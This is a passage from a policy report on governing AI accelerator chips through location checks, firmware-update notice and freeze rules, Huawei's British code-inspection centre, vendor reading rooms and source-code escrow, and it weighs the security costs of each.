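Foster and Neuffer may both be partly right. The physics is well understood, and it is fairly easy to build a check that an honest customer can pass, but much harder to build one within a year that works on many kinds of server and that a determined smuggler can't defeat. The association's objection also fits the Senate bill of May 2025 better than the House's later versions, which accept an audit or a company's certificate. Neuffer's point about trust doesn't depend on feasibility, because even a mandate that works perfectly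 might put customers off.

### Who controls the location check

Supporters of location checks argue that a check can be open and under the owner's control, so it need not resemble a backdoor. NVIDIA's optional Fleet Intelligence agent, which has public source code, is an example of the design they have in mind. A government could inspect the code and watch what the agent sends. Smuggling is a real problem, and a location ping seems a small burden if it makes chips easier to get.

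Critics reply that any mandated update confirms the importing state's fears, because if Washington can make NVIDIA add a location check to machines abroad, it can make NVIDIA add other things. The CAC made nearly the same argument when it cited the lawmakers' proposals as grounds for suspicion, before any of them had become law.

Making the check a legal requirement would limit the owner's control, though the supporters are right that an open program is very different from a hidden function. Under the June text, Commerce could require a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, and efforts to disable the mechanism would count as evidence of tampering. An owner could switch off the check, but BIS might find out, and that could hurt the owner's next application to buy chips.

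The critics' argument is strongest against checks done in firmware, because officials in an importing state can't read a closed update and so couldn't know whether it contained only the promised check. The argument is weaker against checks done by software on the server, and weaker still against physical counts by an inspector. The US government could therefore address much of the objection by choosing methods that don't change the firmware, although the June text did not require this.

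A freeze could conflict with US rules. If the importing state forbade changes to a cluster's firmware, and Commerce accepted only a check that needed new firmware, the operator would have to disobey one of them or stop buying American chips. The list of alternative methods makes this less likely, since the operator could offer an audit instead.

### What other buyers have said

Apart from China, the countries that buy these chips have said very little in public about the bill. None of the main buyers in the Gulf, Southeast Asia or Europe appears to have published a detailed position on mandatory location checks. Their silence doesn't show that they support the bill, because a government waiting for American export licences has good reason not to criticise the people who grant them, and may prefer to raise its concerns in private.

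In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or transship high-performance American AI chips. The requirement uses Malaysia's own export-control law to address the smuggling that worries the US government, without changing anything inside the chips.

The bill's June text seems to have been written with buyers' objections in mind. It directed Commerce to explain how the rules would apply in countries with data-localisation or privacy laws, which might restrict what a cluster can report to a foreign server, and to be flexible where necessary. It also let Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and enough rival foreign chips were available. Buyers with a realistic alternative would therefore have some bargaining power.

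Buyers might gain something too. The original Senate bill presented security mechanisms as a way to relax export controls, so that more partner countries could receive larger shipments with less delay. The June text only called for Commerce to recommend where such flexibility might be possible, so a buyer that agreed to the checks would have no guarantee of easier access.

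## What laws on update notices show, and what a freeze costs

A government can require notice of firmware updates. Carmakers in Europe and China already face such rules, and India has considered one for phones. These rules mainly address the first of the four questions, whether the state is told of an update, but some also let the state delay the update.

### UN Regulation 156 on vehicle software

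Regulation 156 has been in force since 22 January 2021. It applies to cars, goods vehicles, trailers and farm vehicles that permit software updates. Under the text published by the UN (2021), a carmaker goes through two stages:

1. A national approval authority examines how the company prepares, tests, protects and records its updates. If satisfied, it issues a certificate, which lasts up to three years and which it can withdraw.
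2. The authority tests a vehicle of the new type to see whether the company does what its documents describe, and then approves the type.

This audit covers the company more than its code. In Britain, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, officials assess the company's management system and interview the people involved. They don't have to read each update, but the carmaker keeps a file on every one and must be able to produce it on request. The file records the update's purpose, the systems it may affect, the vehicles it is meant for, the configuration before and after, and whether the company sought approval.

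A software identification number, called an RXSWIN, links these files to the vehicle on the road. In the steering example in UL's *Software update management systems according to UNECE R156*, the number begins with "RX79", because UN Regulation 79 covers steering, and continues with the carmaker's own code for the software version. The carmaker keeps a register of all the relevant programs for each number, with their versions and hashes. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port and look it up in the register.

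UL advises carmakers to give each software version a unique number, but the regulation requires a new number only when new software leads to a new or extended approval. An inspector who finds the same number as last year therefore cannot conclude that the software is the same.

Similarly, a carmaker must notify the authority of a change that affects the vehicle type's technical performance or the documents behind its approval, and the authority can then accept it or demand another test. But the company first judges whether it must report an update. The authority reviews those judgements later, paying particular attention to updates the company chose not to report, and it may check only a sample.

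One clause does require notice of every version change. If a carmaker doesn't store the identification number in the vehicle, it must declare its software versions to the authority and renew the declaration with each update. A document summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* proposes deleting this requirement from the revised regulation.

Importing states may also be unable to see the register. A carmaker can get approval in one country and sell its cars in others that apply the regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the text appears to give access only to the authority that granted approval. Participants in the UN talks have asked whether other authorities should have access too.

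The register of hashes would suit accelerators well, but the approval system behind it would be harder to copy. Carmakers accept the audits because they cannot sell a car type without approval, whereas a country that refused to approve an NVIDIA server might just have to go without it.

### China's filing rules for vehicle updates

China asks for more. In April 2022, a centre under its industry ministry (MIIT) told carmakers to file their over-the-air updates, as 42HOW's *MIIT requires OTA filing management, auto companies can no longer act arbitrarily* reported. In February 2025, MIIT and the market regulator (SAMR) tightened the system. CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*, a law firm's account of their notice, describes four cases:

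- If an update leaves the car's main technical parameters unchanged, the company files it and may then go ahead.
- If it changes those parameters, the company also needs a permit for the product change.
- If it concerns autonomous driving functions, the company needs a permit under the rules on market access.
- If it repairs a defect, the company must follow the recall rules and stop making and selling the defective cars at once.

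So the state is told of every update before drivers get it, at least on paper, but delays only the most important ones. The Chinese government's *智能网联汽车产品准入、召回及软件在线升级管理与技术指南*, the technical guide attached to the notice, lists what a filing contains. Each update has a unique identifier. The company states the update's purpose, its likely effects, and the systems, functions and parameters it changes. It also files its rules for numbering software versions and the internet addresses of its update servers. The addresses would help an official recognise traffic from anywhere else.

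The guide requires companies to verify the code themselves, but not to file source code. Inspectors can read version numbers from the car through a standard interface, much as under Regulation 156. The guide also requires users to confirm an update before it is installed.

Enforcement looks modest. CMS notes that the 2025 notice contains no penalties of its own. Under the general recall rules, a company that fails to file required information and then ignores an order to correct this faces a fine of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan, which is very little for a carmaker. SAMR and MIIT's *关于加强智能网联新能源汽车产品召回、生产一致性监督管理与规范宣传的通知* (2025), a draft published in August, would have the two agencies act when an update differs from its filing and carry out special checks on companies that update often. According to Yicai's *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control*, the aim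 is to stop carmakers from using updates to push underdeveloped driver assistance to customers.

Carmakers still update often under the filing rules. Trade figures show 1,257 updates in December 2025 (ChinaEVHome, *China Sees 1,257 Vehicle OTA Feature Updates in December*, 2026) and 774 in April 2026 (ChinaEVHome, *China Sees 774 Vehicle OTA Updates in April*, 2026). These numbers probably count changed functions, and one package can change several. ChinaEVHome attributes the lower April figure to a preference for more targeted upgrades, so the drop is not good evidence that the filing rules slowed carmakers down.

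An office handling accelerator filings would have far less to do. NVIDIA issued eight B200 firmware releases in 17 months, or fewer than six a year. Even with other models and vendors included, a small team could log every release, though reading the firmware would be harder.

### India's proposal for phones

In January 2026, Reuters reported that India was considering a package of 83 security standards for smartphones, including a requirement to alert the government to major updates (carried in Dawn as *India proposes requiring smartphone makers to share source code with govt*, 2026). Phone makers would have to notify the National Centre for Communication Security of major updates and security patches before releasing them. The centre would have the right to test them, according to teiss' *India proposes forcing smartphone makers to give source code in security overhaul*.

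This would have gone further than China's lightest class of filing, because the centre could have examined any major update. The published accounts mention no time limit for the tests. A phone maker with an urgent patch would have wanted one, because its customers would have stayed exposed during testing.

Public debate focused on another part of the package, a review of source code. The industry group MAIT said secrecy and privacy made that review impossible and asked the ministry to drop the proposal, according to The Star's *India proposes forcing smartphone makers to give source code in security overhaul* (2026). The government played down the talks and denied demanding source code, according to LexisNexis' *Is the government seeking phones’ source code?*. That denial did not clearly cover advance notice of updates. It is unclear whether India has since adopted any of the package, so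 the proposal is useful as a design but doesn't show how such a rule works in practice.

### How the United States nearly froze foreign routers

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises radio equipment in the United States, keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that it considers a threat to national security. New models of listed equipment cannot get authorisation. In October 2025 the FCC revised its rules so that makers of listed equipment could no longer use the normal procedure for changing devices they had already sold, including the devices' firmware.

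This became a problem when the FCC began listing whole categories of foreign-made products. It added drones and their critical components on 22 December 2025, then consumer routers on 23 March 2026. As the law firm Wiley explained in *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Consumer-Grade Routers to Covered List*, existing routers kept their authorisation but could have lost their updates. That would have left Americans with millions of devices that nobody was allowed to patch.

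The FCC (2026) waived the ban on updates for existing drones after 30 days, and for routers it issued a waiver on the day it listed them. In May, *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (FCC, 2026) extended both waivers until at least January 2029. When the agency listed foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots on 28 July, it issued a waiver the same day (*Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions*, FCC, 2026).

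The waivers cover updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers", a phrase the FCC reads broadly to include security patches and changes that keep a device compatible with new operating systems. Most such updates are Class I changes, for which the maker generally files nothing. For a Class II change, the maker must submit full information and test results, and cannot market the modified equipment until the FCC acknowledges that the change is acceptable.

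This is the most telling case for a government considering a freeze. American officials distrusted these products enough to bar new models, yet still judged that owners were safer with the manufacturers' updates than without them. The comparison with accelerators isn't exact, because millions of households cannot guard their own routers, whereas a cluster's operator can put it behind a firewall and employ people to watch it. The FCC's choice also lets manufacturers that it considers security risks change the firmware of existing devices, usually without telling the agency.

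### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 takes a different approach. It covers most products with digital elements, which should include accelerators. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of it, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must report severe security incidents through a similar procedure.

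This law does not require anyone to notify an authority of an ordinary update. An EU government would therefore not have been told about the new GPU firmware that NVIDIA released in April 2025 with no fixes listed, or about the repair of the 60-day fault, which was a malfunction and not an attack.

Two other duties, which apply from December 2027, could help a state that delays updates. Manufacturers will have to provide security fixes separately from new functions where this is technically feasible. They will also have to keep each security update available for at least ten years, or for the rest of the product's support period if that is longer. An operator that had frozen its cluster would be less likely to find that the updates it needed were no longer available.

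| Rule | Who tells the state | What about | When | Can the state hold the update? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156 | Carmaker | Changes that affect an approval | Before the changed type is approved | Yes, for those changes |
| China's vehicle rules | Carmaker | Every over-the-air update | Before installation | Yes, where a permit is needed |
| India's phone proposal | Phone maker | Major updates and security patches | Before release | Possibly, while it tests them |
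| FCC waivers | Equipment maker | Class II changes only | Before marketing the changed device | Yes, for those changes |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer | Exploited flaws and severe incidents | Within 24 hours of learning of them | No |

### A notice rule for accelerators

No government appears to have proposed requiring notice of firmware updates to AI accelerators. Singapore's duty to report material changes to designated critical systems comes closest among the laws discussed here, but it allows 30 days after the change. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes an international body that would oversee the authorisation of updates, but no state has taken up the idea.

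All the rules in the table place the duty to notify on the manufacturer. For accelerators, the operator is the better choice because it fetches the update package itself and the importing state can give it orders. NVIDIA would have little reason to file forms in dozens of small markets. The duty should fall on whoever runs the machines, so that a foreign cloud company could not avoid it by making its decisions at head office.

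The operator could file the following before it installs anything:

- the current and new version of every component, including the GPU driver, which carries some of the firmware
- the hash of each package, computed from the file it downloaded
- the vendor's list of changes, or a statement that the vendor gave none
- the planned date and, for an urgent update, the reason

After the installation, the operator would send a second list of versions and, where the hardware supports it, an attestation report. The authority could then compare hashes across operators. If two operators claimed to have installed the same release but filed different hashes, one of them might have a damaged file, or the vendor might have sent them different code.

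The operator cannot give a better account of the changes than it got from the vendor. A large buyer could ask for a more informative account in its purchase contract, and component-by-component notes like AMD's would be a reasonable minimum. The contract should also rule out updates that the vendor pushes without the operator's approval, because the operator cannot file a notice for an update it doesn't know about.

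Fourteen days seems a sensible wait for routine updates. That would give officials time to compare the hashes, look up any listed vulnerabilities, try to unpack the files and ask other governments whether they had seen problems, but not to study the firmware in depth. If they found something worrying, they would need the power to extend the wait.

Urgent fixes need an exception that lets the operator install at once and file within 24 hours. Deciding what counts as urgent is difficult, since NVIDIA's notes for July 2026 mentioned only "security updates" to the GPU tray. A workable test would count a fix as urgent if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor has given it a high severity score, or the operator has seen signs of an attack. Officials could later check a sample of claims of urgency, as approval authorities do with carmakers. They should expect some misuse, because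 a vendor can package an unrelated change with an urgent repair.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose a vendor releases new firmware every $T$ days, and officials take $R$ days to review each release. If the operator would otherwise install every release at once, the share of time that its cluster runs an outdated version is:

$$f = \frac{R}{T} \quad \text{for } R \le T$$

If $R$ is greater than $T$, the next version arrives before the review ends and the cluster is never up to date. A single team that reviewed every release in order would fall $R - T$ days further behind each time. With a 120-day review and a release every 99 days, it would fall 21 days further behind per release, or 105 days after five releases. It could skip to the newest version instead, but some versions would then go unreviewed.

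The intervals below come from the vendors' release histories. AMD released new MI300X firmware most often in the first five months, roughly every 22 days.

| Length of review | B200 since June 2025 (99 days) | MI300X average (52 days) | MI300X at its busiest (22 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7% | 13% | 32% |
| 14 days | 14% | 27% | 64% |
| 30 days | 30% | 58% | Always behind |
| 90 days | 91% | Always behind | Always behind |

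If every update were routine, the 14-day wait in the rule sketched above would leave a B200 cluster on outdated firmware for about 52 days a year, which seems tolerable. A thorough 90-day review would leave it out of date nearly all the time.

The table overstates the delay for many operators, because most wait for a maintenance window to install new firmware. If an operator would have waited 30 days anyway, a 14-day review during that time adds no delay, and a 45-day review that starts at the same time adds only 15 days. The authority should therefore start the review period when the operator downloads the package, not when the operator is ready to install it.

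The table understates the burden in two other ways. A rule that also covers drivers adds releases to review. And releases tend to come close together early in a product's life, when vendors fix the most faults. AMD's average doesn't show this clustering. An authority could set a shorter wait for a machine's first year, although that is also when it knows least about the vendor's firmware.

AI is making it riskier to delay updates. By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year.

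The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. If it stays there while the number of flaws doubles, the number of exploited flaws will double too. Vendors will probably also release fixes more often. If NVIDIA moved to a monthly schedule for the B200, a 14-day review would leave a cluster without the latest firmware 47% of the time instead of 14%. Reviewers can use AI too, and Moore's project suggests it would speed them up a great deal, but only with firmware they can open.

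### What a full freeze requires

A freeze looks simple on paper, because the operator just stops installing updates. To make it hold, and to be able to prove that it has held, a government would need the operator to do much more:

1. **Record the starting point.** The operator lists the version of every component, saves the packages with their hashes, and collects an attestation report from each GPU that can produce one.
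2. **Freeze the driver too.** It carries some of the firmware, and it has to work with the operating system, so the freeze soon limits updates there as well.
3. **Close the routes in.** The operator puts the BMCs on an isolated network, blocks remote support links and limits who holds the administrator passwords. Firmware can also be installed from the server's own operating system, so ordinary users must not get administrator rights on it.
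4. **Check for changes.** The operator or an inspector regularly compares new version lists and attestation reports with the saved ones. BMCs need a separate check.
5. **Prepare the way out.** The operator keeps copies of the reference values and of any intermediate packages that it will need to update again later.

Spare parts make a freeze hard to maintain. A replacement GPU tray may arrive with newer firmware than the rest of the cluster, and rollback protection may stop the operator from installing the older version. If one accelerator in 20 needed replacing each year, Singapore's ASPIRE 2A+, which has 320 accelerators, would receive 16 new ones a year. The operator could buy spares in advance and freeze them with the cluster. Otherwise the authority would have to approve a growing list of exceptions, and after a few years the cluster's "known version" would be a mixture of firmware versions.

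Even a perfect freeze would not stop code already installed from running, or block legitimate commands like those that disabled Viasat's modems.

### What a freeze costs

The longer a freeze lasts, the more it weakens security. An operator that froze a B200's firmware at the April 2025 version would have missed five releases by July 2026, at least two of them with security fixes. Attackers could meanwhile use NVIDIA's later release notes to learn where to look for unpatched flaws. Isolating the network reduces the danger but does little against an employee or an intruder who has already got in.

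A freeze may reduce reliability only slightly once people understand a fault. If each reset that Google advised for the B200's 60-day fault took a server out of use for an hour, the server would lose about 0.07% of its working time. Faults are harder to handle when they have no workaround, or when nobody has explained them because the vendor repaired them without comment.

The effect of a freeze on support is harder to estimate. A vendor may refuse to investigate a problem until the customer installs the current firmware, a common first step in technical support. New versions of AI software may also need a newer driver than the frozen one. A cluster that runs one stable workload, such as a weather model, could tolerate these limits for a long time, but researchers who want to train the latest models would run into them within months.

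For these reasons, a permanent freeze on all updates is a poor default. A short freeze makes more sense, for example while inspectors examine a cluster or two governments argue about a suspicious update. A state could also freeze only some of the firmware. NVIDIA packages firmware for the B200's motherboard and GPU trays separately, so an operator could keep patching the BMC, the part most exposed to network attack, while holding the GPU tray at a known version. However, NVIDIA tests its packages together, and the two trays might stop working well together if the GPU tray's firmware fell too far behind.

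### Advance notice and unpatched flaws

The main objection to notice rules is that a state learns about security holes before anyone has fixed them, and may use those holes to break into other people's systems. China's experience makes this a serious concern.

Since 1 September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report a vulnerability to MIIT within two days of learning of it, whether or not a fix exists. The report must cover the affected product and version and the flaw's technical characteristics. The rules also forbid giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. In December 2021, Chinese media reported that MIIT had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. One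 of the company's engineers had found the flaw and reported it to the developers abroad.

Cary and Del Rosso's *Sleight of Hand* (Atlantic Council, 2023) found that such reports can reach a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* had already noted that Chinese state groups were using a growing number of previously unknown flaws, and judged the new rules a likely reason. That judgment is an inference from timing. Nobody outside China can show that a particular attack began with a particular report, and the groups may also have become better at finding flaws themselves. Still, the reports give an intelligence agency early knowledge of flaws it could exploit, and it would be surprising if it never did so.

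The EU faced the same criticism in October 2023, when dozens of security specialists signed an open letter against the reporting duty in the draft Cyber Resilience Act. They argued that it would give government agencies a running list of unpatched flaws. In the final law, the duty covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting. This limits what the agencies can learn, though a second attacker could still use the information.

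An update notice gives away less than a flaw report because a fix already exists by then, but how much it gives away depends on the timing. Under India's proposal, officials would have received security patches before the public did. They could have compared the new code with the old, found the flaw and attacked phones anywhere in the world until the patch was released. A vendor would have good reason to resist a similar rule for accelerators, and so would every other country that used the same chips.

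If the operator files after downloading a published release, this advantage mostly disappears, because other customers, including customers who work for other intelligence services, can already download the package the officials receive. The state is then the one at risk while its own clusters wait for approval, which is another argument for a short wait and a quick route for urgent fixes.

The filings would still need protection. Together they would list the country's AI clusters, the exact firmware on each, and the date the operator planned to fix any known vulnerabilities. An attacker could use this to see which clusters were vulnerable and for how long. The authority could reduce the danger by keeping the register off the internet, giving few people access to it, and storing operators' names separately from the version lists.

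## What source-code inspection and escrow have achieved

A government can learn from an update notice that firmware has changed, but someone has to read the new code, preferably as source code, to find out what it does. Britain reviewed the code in Huawei's telecoms equipment for more than ten years and published unusually frank reports on how the reviews went.

### A Huawei building with British staff

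Huawei won a large contract with BT in 2004 and later supplied most of Britain's other big networks. In November 2010, it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Staff there looked for weaknesses in the Huawei products that British operators used or planned to use.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* (2015) states that Huawei owned the centre and paid all its costs, while GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, set the security requirements. GCHQ also sponsored the staff's clearances, which had to be at the level required of intelligence officers. The managing director until 2015 had worked at GCHQ for 40 years.

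In 2013, Parliament's intelligence committee recommended that GCHQ employ the centre's staff itself. The UK Government reviewed the centre and decided to keep them at Huawei, mainly because Huawei employees could get full access to equipment, code and design teams. It created an oversight board instead, with a chairman from GCHQ and a deputy from Huawei. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence and repeatedly found no major concerns. There were small lapses, such as in 2019, when three reports on minor issues reached Huawei before they had formally gone to the government or the operators.

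### Six years with incomplete source code

The centre evaluated some products alone and others in a copy of an operator's network. Since 2012 it had normally reported flaws to the government, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. It could delay giving Huawei the details of a nationally significant flaw, and did so in 2019.

It didn't have all the code, however. According to the *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), the staff first tried to establish binary equivalence in 2011 and failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for the features British operators had bought. Huawei promised the complete code in December 2016 and delivered it in 2017, and every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

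Inspectors worked for about six years from incomplete Huawei source code, though the HCSEC Oversight Board doesn't allege that Huawei was hiding anything. The board's first two reports told ministers that the risks had been "sufficiently mitigated", and its *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) reached the same conclusion, although by then the board knew about the missing code. A government that inspects firmware should therefore try to compile it at the start, because missing files are much easier to overlook when only reading the code.

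| Report | Year covered | Staff | Product evaluations | Matching inspected code to deployed code | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2014 | 25 | 5 | Centre develops tools | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2016 | 2015 | 30 | 10 | Early work "shows promise" | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2017 | 2016 | – | – | Source incomplete, builds not repeatable | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2018 | 2017 | – | 27 | One product matched | Limited assurance |
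| 2019 | 2018 | 38 | 39 | Checks on pilot products unfinished | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | 2019 | 39 | 42 | Eight builds matched | Limited assurance |
| 2021 | 2020 | 39 | 24 | Eight builds matched | No overall improvement in quality |

The board lowered its verdict in the *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018), mainly because nobody could trace the inspected code to the programs running in British networks and because Huawei relied on outside software whose support would end before support for the products themselves. The board praised the centre's competence every year, and the lower verdict was not a criticism of it.

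### Why the code would not match

Engineers build a program by using a compiler and other tools to turn source code into a binary, the machine code that a device runs. To check for binary equivalence, HCSEC had to recreate Huawei's build environment, build the product from the source code and compare the result with the version Huawei had released. The two could differ, as long as HCSEC's staff could explain every difference.

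The *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) explains why this was so hard:

- The virtual machines that Huawei used for building often contained leftovers from earlier builds and source code that had nothing to do with the product.
- Some compilers were out of date and could produce different output from the same source.
- Some tools changed how they optimised the code according to settings on the computer where they ran.
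- Components with the same version number could contain significantly different code.

Huawei and HCSEC tried to fix the process for four pilot products. They first succeeded with broadband equipment, but no British operator could install that version because it depended on other software versions their networks didn't have. By the end of 2019 HCSEC had matched eight builds. This was progress, but each match was still a special project for Britain rather than a normal result of Huawei's process, and the government's experts doubted the progress would last. Huawei promised binary equivalence for all officially released versions of the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. The last published report covers 2020, so there is no public evidence of whether Huawei kept the promise.

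An accelerator vendor with a modern build process might do much better. But a government can't assume this about NVIDIA, AMD or Huawei's Ascend division without trying a build.

### What the inspectors found

HCSEC reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018. In one release of the software for a 4G base station, it found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions. Huawei had cut these to six in a later release, but that release still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

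The source code also revealed practices that a reader of the binary could easily have misunderstood. Huawei had told its programmers to use safe functions for copying memory. Some had written code that appeared to call a safe function, but an instruction elsewhere replaced it with the unsafe one. The board thought some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice".

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that oversaw the work, did not believe that the Chinese state had caused these defects. That judgement covered only the flaws the staff found, and did not rule out a deliberate backdoor in code they had not matched or had not read. "Limited assurance" meant roughly that Britain understood the equipment's weaknesses well enough to manage them for now, but could not promise to do so in the long term.

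Inspection also gave the government some control over repairs. In 2019 HCSEC found critical flaws in broadband equipment, and NCSC told Huawei to patch them and rewrite the code that caused them. Huawei patched them on time, but the patch added a command that could switch off the product's other protections. As with Supermicro's repeated repairs, someone had to inspect the fix too.

### How the arrangement weakened

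The United States put Huawei on its trade blacklist in May 2019, and the listing covered HCSEC because it was part of Huawei's British company. The listing delayed some of the centre's tools and equipment. The *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* records that Huawei moved the centre to a separate company in November 2020 because that was the only way to keep it working.

By then, Washington had tightened its rules again, and NCSC feared that it could no longer adequately assure some redesigned products. In July 2020 the British government announced that operators must remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027. It was forced to act because a third country's export rules had changed the products faster than the inspectors at Banbury could follow, not because of anything they had found. With American accelerators, the US government would control both the exports and the vendor, so an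 inspection agreement would be even more vulnerable to a policy change.

The board has also published no report since 2021. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* relays a Telegraph report that a minister decided not to publish. According to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*, the government later ended the board's work and replaced it with "stronger departmental governance arrangements".

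### Microsoft's and Kaspersky's reading rooms

Microsoft has let governments read source code for Windows and other products since 2003. Approved officials can read it online or at the company's centres in several countries, but they cannot take it away. Microsoft doesn't appear to offer them a routine way to build Windows and compare the result with the copies on a ministry's computers. Dozens of countries have joined the programme, but none seems to have published a technical account of what its officials found, though officials may have reported flaws privately.

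The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky opened its first reading room in Zurich in 2018, after the US government ordered its agencies to remove the company's software. It later added others in Europe, Asia and Latin America. Visitors can examine the source code, updates and detection rules. They can also have the software rebuilt to check that it matches the public version. This goes further than Microsoft's programme and addresses the problem that delayed HCSEC's work.

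In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software in the United States and gave the company until the end of September to stop updating existing copies. Kaspersky had offered to have an outside reviewer check its updates, but the department decided that no such measure would be enough. An antivirus program needs new detection rules many times a day, so a source-code inspection soon goes out of date. An inspection of B200 firmware would go out of date in about three months.

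Reading rooms are much cheaper than a permanent centre, and a small country could ask for access to one. But the vendor decides what visitors may see, which tools they may use and how long they stay. Before sending anyone, a government should ask for the complete source code, the right to build it, and permission to run its own analysis tools, including AI models, on the vendor's premises.

### India's rule for cameras

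Since April 2025, India has required makers of internet-connected surveillance cameras to submit hardware, software and source code to government-approved laboratories before selling new models. The rule applies to Indian and foreign companies, though officials were mainly concerned about Chinese cameras. India later considered a source-code review for phones but has not made it law.

The laboratories soon had a backlog. Reuters reported that by 28 May 2025 they had completed tests on 35 of 342 applications, only one of them from a foreign company. Manufacturers complained about the delays and about exposing their code. Outsiders can see how the rule has affected sales, but they cannot judge its effect on security because the government has not published a list of the flaws its laboratories found. It is also unclear how closely the laboratories examine firmware released after a camera has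 passed.

| Arrangement | Who controls access | Can the inspectors build the code? | Published findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCSEC | Huawei and the British government | Yes, with great difficulty | Detailed until 2021 |
| Microsoft's centres | Microsoft | Apparently not as a routine | None known |
| Kaspersky's centres | Kaspersky | Yes | No detailed government report known |
| India's camera tests | Indian government | Unclear | None known |

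India can insist on source-code inspection because camera makers want to sell to its huge market and buyers there can choose another brand. Huawei had similar reasons to cooperate with Britain. A country that buys a few thousand accelerators has much less bargaining power, and banning them would hurt its own researchers more than NVIDIA. A group of importing states, or a customer as large as a Gulf investment fund, would have a better chance of securing inspection.

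### How escrow would work for accelerator firmware

Escrow means that the vendor deposits its source code with a third party, which releases it to the customer only on agreed conditions. Businesses have long used it as insurance against a software supplier's bankruptcy. For accelerator firmware it could work as follows:

1. **Deposit.** For each release, the vendor gives the escrow agent the source code, the exact compilers and other build tools, the build instructions and the hardware documents that a new engineer would need. It also lists any parts that belong to other companies.
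2. **Test build.** The agent builds the firmware on a clean computer with no network connection and no help from the vendor. If a file or tool is missing, the build fails.
3. **Comparison.** The agent computes a hash of its own build and compares it with the hash of the firmware that operators received.
4. **Storage.** The agent keeps the deposit offline and gives the government a certificate with the version number and the hash.
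5. **Release.** The agent hands over the deposit if an agreed event occurs, for example if the vendor goes bankrupt, ends support or leaves a serious flaw unrepaired for 90 days.

The comparison needs some care, because the vendor adds a signature to the finished code and the agent cannot reproduce it. The agent therefore has to separate the signature from the shipped file and compare only the code:

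$$H(C_{\text{built}}) = H(C_{\text{shipped}})$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $C$ is the code without its signature. If the hashes match, the deposited source almost certainly produced the firmware. If they differ, the cause may be harmless, such as a date the compiler inserted, so the agent has to investigate.

When firmware is encrypted, as NVIDIA's is for the DGX H100, the agent could not tell whether an unencrypted copy from the vendor matched the code in the encrypted file. To check, it would need either the decryption key or an attestation report from a working GPU to compare with its own build. The report would help only if NVIDIA documented exactly which code each measurement covers.

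Each new release also makes the last deposit out of date, so the contract should require a new deposit and test build every time.

The release conditions might fail when a country most needed them. If the US government ordered NVIDIA to stop supporting a country's clusters, the order could also forbid an American escrow agent from handing over the source code. An agent in a neutral country would be safer, but US export rules cover technology as well as goods, so NVIDIA might need a licence to deposit the code there.

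### Source code without the signing key

If a government's engineers received everything in an escrow release, they could study the firmware, look for backdoors and work out the cause of a fault such as the B200's 60-day hang. But they could not install a repair, because secure boot would reject firmware without NVIDIA's signature.

Depositing the signing key as well would be dangerous, because anyone who stole it could sign malicious firmware for every machine that accepts that key, including machines in other countries. Vendors also can't easily replace a key once chips permanently contain its public half.

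The danger grows with each deposit. Suppose each of the 25 countries where NVIDIA has supported "AI factories" received a copy of the key, and each copy had a 1% chance of theft in a year. The chance of at least one theft would be:

$$1 - 0.99^{25} \approx 22\%$$

Over five years it would be about 72%. The 1% is invented, but even a much lower figure would be hard to accept for a key that could compromise a large part of the world's computing.

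Vendors lose secrets as well. In February 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's network and stole data that included two expired certificates for signing Windows software. Other criminals soon used them to make malicious programs look like NVIDIA's. These weren't the keys for accelerator firmware, but the theft shows how quickly people other than the thieves can use a stolen signing key.

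Source escrow is therefore useful for diagnosis and audit but not for independent repair. To make repairs, an owner would need a machine designed to accept the owner's own signature.

### The Clipper chip

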